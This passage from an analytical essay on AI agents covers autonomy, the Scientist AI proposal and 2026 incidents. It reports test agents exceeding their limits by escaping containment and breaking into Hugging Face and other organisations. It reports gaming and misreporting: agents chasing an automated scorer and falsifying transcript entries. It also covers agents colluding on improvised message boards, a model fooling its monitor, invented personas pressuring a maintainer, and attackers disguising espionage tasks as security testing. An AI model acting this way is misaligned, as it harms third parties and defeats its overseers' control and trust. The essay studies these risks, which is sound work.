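Making the system return only probabilities doesn't prevent this. The customer's program could list three possible actions and ask how likely each is to lead to 10,000 subscribers. If the answers are 2%, 5% and 11%, the program takes the third action and makes a new list. An ordinary language model could write the lists. This takes more questions and probably gives worse plans, since the program can't choose a good plan that never appears on a list.

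If the question-answerer has no goals of its own, an agent built this way would have only the customer's goal, which removes one of the dangers of agents. But the other dangers would return. If somebody threatened to shut the newsletter down, copying it to another server might be the action most likely to lead to 10,000 subscribers, and the program would then copy it, even though nobody had trained any part of the system to preserve itself.

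A system that only makes recommendations can also affect the world as an agent would, if people do whatever it recommends. Drivers formally choose every turn, but Gwern notes that those who follow Google Maps without thinking can congest whole neighbourhoods.

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch for long series of questions about one goal, though a customer could spread the questions over many accounts.

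### How much agency people had granted by 2026

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of a regular survey, documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Of these, 24 had come out or gained major agentic features in the previous two years. The index's *Further Details* page rates their autonomy on a scale from level 1, where the user operates the agent, to level 5, where the user only observes. Agents that control a web browser were at level 4 or 5 and gave the user little chance to intervene partway through a task. Only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy had any published evaluation of their safety as agents.

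The Index doesn't show what share of AI use is agentic, because it left out anything with less than intermediate autonomy. Staufer and colleagues also cite a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025, in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. "Experimenting" might mean one pilot project, and they warn that such reports are prone to hype. There is more solid evidence from programming. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

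The computing power to run agents is also growing. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 could run 4.6 times as many agents as those sold by a year earlier, largely because of newer chips. It expects slower growth after that. People may be running fewer agents than the chips allow, because the same chips can also be used to answer questions.

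Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks switched off. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate could be sensible. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

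The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than real users. But real users are probably not careful enough for step-by-step approval to give strong protection.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for many customers. In this mode, the agent no longer asks a person before each action. A separate automatic check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. If the check keeps blocking the agent, the agent goes back to asking the user. The check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic also says that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more finished code changes, although keen adopters may already have been more productive. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison, which is a reason for some caution about the exact size of the advantage.

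Users still do some supervising. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, against 3% of individual requests. Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy found that new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of its turns and experienced users in about 9%. It also found some sign of human involvement in 73% of the actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. People seem to be giving up approval in advance, which they were bad at, and keeping the ability to step in. Stepping in works for mistakes that take a while to do damage, but not for those that do it before anyone notices, such as wiping a database.

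People give AI systems agency quickly and with fairly little persuasion. But most of these agents write software, and users can usually undo what the agents have done. People might not give agency to a system they believed could take over the world.

### The case for a scientist without goals

Many of the greatest benefits people want from AI, such as new medicines and better forecasts, would come from what the systems know. Developers could provide much of this benefit without giving the systems agency. Scientists have also given up promising work because of its dangers, as many of those working towards mirror life did in 2024. Since agency comes in degrees, keeping it out of the most capable systems could reduce the danger even if millions of weaker agents were still used for tasks such as booking flights.

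Bengio and colleagues accept that competition drives developers towards agents, and think only global coordination can stop this. They argue that countries would find it easier to agree on limits if they had a safe way to get most of the benefits. For this purpose they propose Scientist AI, a system designed to explain the world without having goals for what happens in it.

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses the theories to give the probability of an answer to a question. Let $D$ be the data, $x$ the question, $y$ a possible answer and $T$ a theory that takes $\ell(T)$ bits to write down. Ideally the system would calculate

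$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(y \mid x, T)\,P(T \mid D), \qquad P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,2^{-\ell(T)}$$

The right-hand formula gives a theory more weight if it fits the data well and less if it is long. A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The left-hand formula averages the theories' predictions using these weights. Nobody could list every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the answer.

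Averaging across theories makes the system cautious. Suppose an agent asks to change the settings of a chemical plant. One theory, with 70% of the weight, implies a 1% chance of an accident, and another, with 30%, implies a 20% chance. A system that relied on the likelier theory would report 1%. The weighted average is 6.7%, so if the plant's owners block anything above 5%, the change doesn't go ahead. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to act as a guardrail on other people's agents, as well as help scientists directly. The guardrail is useful even if people build agents anyway.

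Several parts of Scientist AI's design are meant to keep it from acquiring goals. Today's language models learn partly by imitating the writing of people, who have goals, including survival. Scientist AI would instead treat most text as evidence. If a newspaper said that X is true, the system would record that the newspaper said so and leave open whether X is true. Its training would also never reward it for the effects of people using its answers. Because its score would depend only on a fixed set of data, it would lack the incentive to please users that comes from being scored on their satisfaction.

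Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned this into a formal argument. They consider all the predictors that training might produce, and call one dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would carry too high a risk of some serious harm. Their bound is

$$P(\text{training gives a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training has favoured any of them, and $C$ is the factor by which training could increase that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

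The inequality is not very controversial. The important claims are that $R$ and $C$ are small. The paper argues that $R$ is small because the harms in question would require a predictor to underestimate danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way, which few predictors would do by chance. It argues that $C$ is small because training that ignores consequences should not favor those few. Both claims are plausible, but the paper supports them with arguments, not measurements. The result also does not cover harm from honest mistakes or from several predictors working together.

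### Predictions that affect what they predict

A system without goals can still influence events. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that once people act on a prediction, it becomes one of the causes of what happens. For example, if a system announces a 90% chance of a bank run, depositors might rush to withdraw their money, but if it announces 5%, they might stay at home. Either forecast would then look accurate. An honest system could therefore give either number, and which one it gives may determine whether the bank survives.

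The paper's solution is to report a set of values instead of picking one. Bengio and colleagues had suggested asking what would happen in an imagined world where the system didn't exist or had no effect. This gives the system no opportunity to steer events, but its answer then describes a world in which nobody has heard it. That makes no difference for a question about the structure of a protein, but it could make a large one for a question about an election.

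### Progress and misuse

Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero has since received C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA was donating computing power to train and test parts of the system at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. The 2026 safety paper describes what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method.

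In their 2025 paper, Scientist AI's designers, Bengio and colleagues, list designing biological weapons and writing propaganda among the things someone could do with it. They also describe the conversion argument. Their main technical defence is to use a second copy of Scientist AI to judge whether a question or answer is too dangerous. They stress that technical measures are not enough and that laws and treaties would also be needed.

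If Scientist AI works, it removes the danger of goals that nobody chose. It does not by itself address Nielsen's worry that a system very good at finding truths will find dangerous ones. Someone who stole the system could leave out the guardrail, and would then have an excellent adviser and most of what is needed to build an excellent agent.

### Limits short of a ban

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) envisions very advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, rather than a single agent with goals of its own. For example, in drug development, one service might propose molecules, another predict their side effects and another plan a trial, each with a fixed budget and an end date. People would choose between the results. No single system would have the job of getting the drug to market, so none would gain much by deceiving the regulator.

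Someone or something still has to join the services together. People can do it, but that brings back the delay that puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and an AI system that does it has the overall goal that Drexler wanted to avoid giving to any one system. Coding agents already work a little like this, handing parts of a job to short-lived helpers while the main agent keeps track of the whole job. Drexler did not think services made agents irrelevant. In a later passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he says he takes the importance of concerns about agents for granted.

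Mitchell and colleagues set the limit at systems that write and run their own code, which is fairly clear. But Claude Code and Codex already do this, and software engineering makes up nearly half of the actions that Anthropic recorded from agents built on its models. To comply, companies would have to withdraw some of their most popular products, which is much harder than agreeing not to build something new. A developer could also technically comply by letting the agent choose from a fixed menu of functions that included "run this command".

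Microsoft would keep agents but restrict how they behave. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, described by THE Journal in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Its models would have to allow shutdown, and to fail at a task if they could complete it only by getting round the rules. These requirements target the persistence that makes an agent with a goal harder to contain than a faulty trading program. When Microsoft published the draft in September 2026, it had not yet used it in training, and it planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code covers only Microsoft's own models, and training a model to follow such rules during a difficult task is much harder than writing them.

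### Withholding capability instead

Developers could keep their systems agentic but make them less capable of particular kinds of harm. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which is still above the previous model's 33%.

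The model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over its predecessor at hacking, presumably because a system that is good at programming in general can work out a lot about breaking into programs. But its failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack needed five tasks like those in the test, each with one try and an independent chance of success, the chance of completing it would fall from 61% to 35%. The chance would fall much less for an attacker who could retry.

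Moonshot made the model available to download on 4 November. By December it led other downloadable models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone with the skill and the computers can now train the model on the missing material. That takes more effort than putting a model in an agent loop, which free software can do. So withheld capability is probably somewhat harder to restore than withheld agency, although in this case there was also less of it to restore.

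Removing knowledge works best where the dangerous part is specialised and has few other uses. It works poorly for hacking, because defenders need the same skills. It may work better for the details of making a particular virus more contagious.

### The price of a limit, and who has to obey it

Both sides could agree on most of this and still disagree about how much performance a non-agentic design gives up. Gwern expects it to give up a lot, because he thinks agents will be better at thinking as well as acting. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become more accurate and safer as it gets more computing power. Nobody can compare Scientist AI with an agent of similar cost until LawZero has a system to test.

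How much is lost by keeping a person in charge of the action clearly depends on the work. Amdahl's law explains why the loss is sometimes tiny. If a drug needs eight years of trials, an AI system that could act without waiting two days for a committee would save almost no time. In share trading or defence against a fast cyberattack, a two-day wait would make the system worthless. It is therefore realistic to hope that people will withhold agency in much of science and medicine, but much less so in trading, programming and war, where several of the incentives for agents are also strongest.

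The other disagreement is about whether limits can bind everyone. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in the Index ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so for now, rules for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would reach nearly all of them. If the danger is mainly that ordinary agents have accidents, and have more of them as the number of agents grows, such rules could prevent most of the damage. But if one sufficiently capable agent could cause a catastrophe alone, the rules would protect the world only until someone outside them could download or steal a model that capable.

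## What AI agents did without authorisation in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents had attacked, or tried to attack, real organisations or people during tests. The tests measured hacking ability, so the agents had been asked to attack something, but nobody had asked them to attack those targets. The incidents give evidence on two disputed questions, whether agents cause harm that nobody asked for and whether they can carry out long, coordinated attacks.

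### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began with a test called ExploitGym, which OpenAI was using to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to use a particular flaw to break into a program, and prove it did so by retrieving a secret piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to find the limit of what its models could do.

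OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but both restrictions failed. Agents could reach the internet from 8 July, and on 11 July they got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The recorded campaign lasted about four and a half days, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the time inside Hugging Face at about two and a half days.

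In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's site. Less than 13 hours after reaching the first worker, they had administrator-level access across several groups of computers. They also collected many passwords and keys and downloaded four private collections of source code.

The only customer content the agents opened at Hugging Face was five datasets, which seem to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. In its first *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it found its published software clean. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira, who noticed that the agents ran destructive cloud commands only in a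 mode that simulates the result. According to OpenAI, the agents also broke into four accounts on four online services.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found a slightly different motive. It reports on an outside investigation in which two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs, but believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had got in the wrong way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

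Hundreds of agents broke into a company to get around a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't running. If there was no check, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

### Cooperation that nobody arranged

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. Most, and perhaps all, of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers.

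The main exchange started when an agent decided its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted over a thousand messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the new agent sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that received them often passed parts on to others.

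Agents also developed rules under which they named owners for shared resources and could put an action on hold or veto it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some started signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. The rules often worked, but not always. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when it received none.

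Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but give the other agents useful information. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for these experiments.

Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined once it was under way. The few that stayed out did not stop it. Those that joined recognised that the attack was outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

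No person told these agents to work together, but OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to channels that nobody had approved. During training, agents sometimes improvised such channels and were rewarded for results they reached that way. The incident is strong evidence that agents trained to cooperate will do so without permission. It is much weaker evidence about agents with no such training, or agents from rival developers with different goals.

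Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. The main numbers are probably about right, but some of the more impressive stories of teamwork may partly reflect how the model summarised them.

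### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Late that month, an internal team saw one doing so and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

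On 4 July the agents generated so much traffic that they knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. Investigators found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, replaced it and blocked the routes it knew about. It allowed the tests to resume on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, cut off access on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. The investigation that linked OpenAI to the attack began only on 19 July, after another alert, about suspicious activity inside OpenAI. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the link on 20 July, nine days after its agents first got in.

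OpenAI has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but people received the June alert and let the test continue.

### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in any of OpenAI's attempts. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they were allowed to work longer.

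The effects of task difficulty and working time are hard to separate here, because an agent with an impossible task keeps working after others have finished. Whichever mattered more, the agents that looked for forbidden methods were those that could not succeed with permitted ones.

Training had made this more likely. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. The boat race involved the same kind of mistake, but the system there could only steer a boat.

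### Fake identities and a cautious maintainer

The AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, using simulated networks as targets and with the developers' hacking filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

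Unauthorised actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence for a difference between the models.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on alert people, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

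Agents also cooperated in this case. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts. OpenAI's research model was therefore not the only one to cooperate unprompted, although this cooperation involved only a few agents and was much less organised than that of the 700 agents with a system of vetoes.

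Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. Errors in some of the instructions made the challenge seem to have no permitted solution, which fits OpenAI's explanation. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is still unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

### Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures

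OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The three incidents covered six runs. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026. In all four, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test was misconfigured and Claude could reach the real internet.

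In the first case, the made-up target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took several hundred rows of data and deleted some records. In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software library for programmers. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation, then stopped after it identified its target as real. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems after it was unable to abort its task.

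Anthropic doesn't say how many organisations the fourth incident affected. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes a break-in at one, while Anthropic's summary refers to "third parties". The incidents therefore affected at least four organisations in total, not counting the owners of the other systems that ran the package. When Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the original three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

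Meta's case appears to involve one organisation, which Meta has not named. Meta said in a statement quoted by the Shepparton News that its model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" after the testing company Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Irregular had also built the environment for the three incidents that Anthropic first reported. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports, citing an unnamed source, that it changed the other company's internal systems.

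| Who ran the test | How the agents reached the internet | Organisations they broke into | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Got past containment | Hugging Face, plus some accounts on other services | Hugging Face |
| AISI | AISI allowed it | None reported | AISI |
| Anthropic (four incidents) | Misconfigured tests | At least four | Anthropic, up to seven months later |
| Meta | Misconfigured test | One | Not disclosed |

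### Harm that nobody asked for

These cases settle the narrow form of the first dispute. Agents broke into organisations, copied private data and deleted records although nobody responsible for them had asked them to, which makes them rogue agents in the sense used here. Even where nothing was permanently lost, the victims had to replace passwords, rebuild machines and investigate what had happened.

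The cases don't show an agent with a harmful aim of its own. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass their test. Arguably, passing had replaced the goal OpenAI intended, which was an honest measure of their skill. But passing a test is still a modest aim, and the danger came from how far the agents would go to achieve it.

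The attack on Hugging Face also helps to separate the effect of goals from the effects of access and speed. Unlike Knight Capital's trading software, OpenAI's agents got past a barrier, then got past it again after OpenAI repaired it. This is the extra damage one would expect from agents with goals. The Anthropic and Meta incidents are weaker evidence because the route to the internet was open by mistake.

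A reasonable objection is that these agents had been told to hack, so it was less surprising for them to break into a computer other than their target than it would be for a bookkeeping agent to break into one. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. Serious incidents of this type were therefore very rare, at least in Anthropic's records.

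It also matters whether the agents believed they were acting on real systems. In July Anthropic said that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had been told that everything was simulated. By September it had changed its mind. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the date was in 2026. When Anthropic restarted the model from points midway through the attack, with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

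The research model that stopped by itself continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its stopping is less reassuring than it first seemed. OpenAI's agents recognised that they were outside their task, so a mistaken belief can't excuse what they did.

A better reason for calm is that all of these tests ran without some of the protections that customers' agents have. OpenAI created a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task, and found in preliminary experiments that its products' software and standing instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the attack runs it checked. Anthropic says the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents.

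Even a hundredfold reduction could leave many attacks, because products run far more often than tests. Suppose agents attack an outside system in one of every 100 test sessions and one of every 10,000 product sessions. A million product sessions would still lead to 100 attacks. The real number is probably much lower, since few customers set impossible hacking tasks. But developers switch the safeguards off to measure what a model can do, and they have to do this before release, when they know least about the model.

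When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This somewhat supports Thorstad's expectation that such mistakes become rarer as systems improve. OpenAI's finding that forbidden probing increased during training is evidence against it. The two results are compatible if the behaviour depends on what developers reward, in which case greater capability alone will not solve the problem.

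### A long attack, with someone else paying

The Hugging Face incident shows that current agents can carry out a long, coordinated attack. Hundreds of them kept it up for days, shared discoveries and switched between lines of attack. Most of their actions failed, according to Forlini, but a failure rarely set them back much, so they tried something else. The argument that an attack with many steps is unlikely to succeed is weakest when agents can retry like this.

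However, the agents did not have to do everything that a rogue agent might need to do. OpenAI was paying for the computers and didn't know it needed to switch them off, so the agents did not have to raise money, rent chips, or move their model out of OpenAI's reach. Mythos 5 did try to get money during its attack, to pay for something it needed. Every method it tried failed, and it then found a free alternative. This is one small case, but it suggests that getting resources is a real obstacle and that a persistent agent may find a way to do without them.

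The evidence on detection is also mixed. Each of the attack's thousands of actions was a chance to notice it, and Hugging Face did notice. OpenAI had far better access to the agents' reasoning and commands, but missed what they were doing to Hugging Face until after it was over. The argument that rogue agents are at a disadvantage because their operators can watch them holds only if the operators do so. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, nobody was reading most of what they wrote.

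Some of the agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. The alterations they caught were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile fully with the altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues are describing different records. In any case, a monitor that relies on an agent's own account is a weak defence. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor, too, that everything was simulated.

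Despite their organisation, by 13 July the agents had not achieved their goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that no single agent would have reached, but they can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agent that gave out so many assignments seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face after finding it had no connection with the test's targets. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would presumably have been more interested in administrator access to a large company.

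### Why the small losses say little about the worst case

Nobody died in any of these incidents, and no company has reported ruinous losses. But we can infer very little from so few cases about the most damage rogue agents could do.

One reason is simply the number of cases. Counting Anthropic's four separately, there were seven incidents, none of them catastrophic. Suppose that each had the same chance $q$ of ending in catastrophe, independently of the rest. The chance of seeing none in seven would be

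$$(1-q)^7$$

This is 48% if $q$ is 10%, and still about 5% if $q$ is 35%. Nobody is suggesting that $q$ was really close to 35%, but seven incidents are too few to distinguish a 10% chance from one in a million.

A more important reason is that the losses reflected the agents' goals, so they don't show the most damage the agents could have done. At Hugging Face they had administrator-level access, private source code and keys to several internal services, and they used these to look for information about a test. They also changed the code in one private repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but the proposal was closed without the change being released. Many organisations download models and software from Hugging Face, so an agent with the same access and a goal that involved tampering with them might have done harm far beyond one company. It might also have failed, because tampering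 is easier to notice than reading, so the access alone doesn't show how much damage was possible.

On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research computing and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that monitored its security. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products. Still, agents with access to the monitoring system are well placed to do something worse if they have a reason to.

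Luck played some part in limiting the losses. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face did not cut off the rest until the following day. If the coordinators had kept running, the attack might have gone further, or the agents might have given up anyway because they were finding nothing useful.

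The small losses suggest that when a current agent goes astray while pursuing a narrow task, the typical result is an expensive security incident rather than a disaster. They don't help much in predicting what would happen if the person in charge of the agents wanted to cause damage and gave them a destructive task.

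## What a human attacker gains from an agent rather than an adviser

Criminals and spies have been giving AI agents destructive tasks since at least 2025. An attacker seems to gain a lot by delegating an attack on computers to an AI system instead of only asking it for advice, because an agent can carry out such an attack by itself. The gain is probably much smaller for attacks with germs or chemicals, because somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

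### After the first instruction

People who study AI risk usually separate misuse, where humans use AI to do bad things, from misalignment, where an AI system does bad things that nobody wanted. In a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction. He argued that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to go off and do something, and that what happens next will look much like the behaviour of a misaligned agent "except for the very first bit".

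Much of the defensive work also overlaps. A company needs similar tools to monitor what its agents do and what its users ask for. Looking for a model that might suddenly turn against its developers is like looking for one that somebody has sabotaged to misbehave on a signal, because in both cases an unusual input completely changes the model's behaviour.

Ngo prefers to talk about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to take power illegitimately. He thinks defenders need to know how powerful such a group is, but usually don't need to know whether the humans or the machines are in charge. For example, if terrorists are the main biological threat, there is a good case against releasing capable models for anyone to download. If the main threat is governments, which built most of the worst biological weapons, the conclusion might be the opposite, because governments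 will have the models anyway and wider access could help everyone else defend themselves.

Ngo seems right about what the victim sees. Hugging Face cut off the intruding agents without knowing whose they were, and its staff would have had to do much the same work if a criminal had sent them.

The first instruction matters a lot for estimating damage, though, because a human backer removes most of the extra steps that a rogue agent faces and decides what the agent does once it has broken in. OpenAI's agents used their access to Hugging Face to look for clues about a test, whereas an extortionist would have used it to extort money.

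If the rest of Ngo's argument holds, criminal cases are also evidence about rogue agents, because they show what an agent can do once it has a harmful goal.

### An espionage campaign with little human work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first well-documented case of large-scale delegation. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a few of them.

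The operators had built a program around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude searched a database for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

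At the midpoints of the first pair of ranges, six minutes of human attention produced two and a half hours of work by the agent, so one person could in theory have kept 25 such operations going at once. With only an adviser, that person would have had to type the commands and could have managed one or two.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes security specialists' scepticism about the 80-90% figure. The scepticism is reasonable, because Anthropic estimated the operation's autonomy partly from the speed and pattern of requests, and it could see only what happened through Claude. The share of work done by AI is also a poor measure of uplift. The group relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools, and such tools could scan networks automatically long before language models existed. If Claude starts a scanner that anyone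 could have started, the scan counts towards the AI's share but adds little to what the group could do.

Claude was not very reliable either. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

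### A hundred companies for about $5,000

A year later, at least one attacker seemed to do almost no checking. In *Inside Cairn*, an investigation for the security company NorForge, Snorre Fagerland (2026) found more than 20 control panels that hackers had left open to anyone on the internet. The panels belonged to Cairn, free software that coordinates AI agents working on a problem. The user sets a starting point and a goal. The agents work towards the goal by posting what they discover on a shared board and deciding what to try next. A person can add hints to the board but doesn't have to. Cairn therefore comes with the kind of message board that OpenAI's agents had to improvise to cooperate.

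Fourteen of the panels seemed to belong to the same Chinese-speaking operation, which had set up more than 1,100 attack projects, mostly against organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia. Fagerland thinks the operation aimed to gain lasting access to online shops and payment systems and make money from it later. It also seemed to find targets automatically. One typical task began with a list of real shopping sites where a program had already confirmed that customers could place orders.

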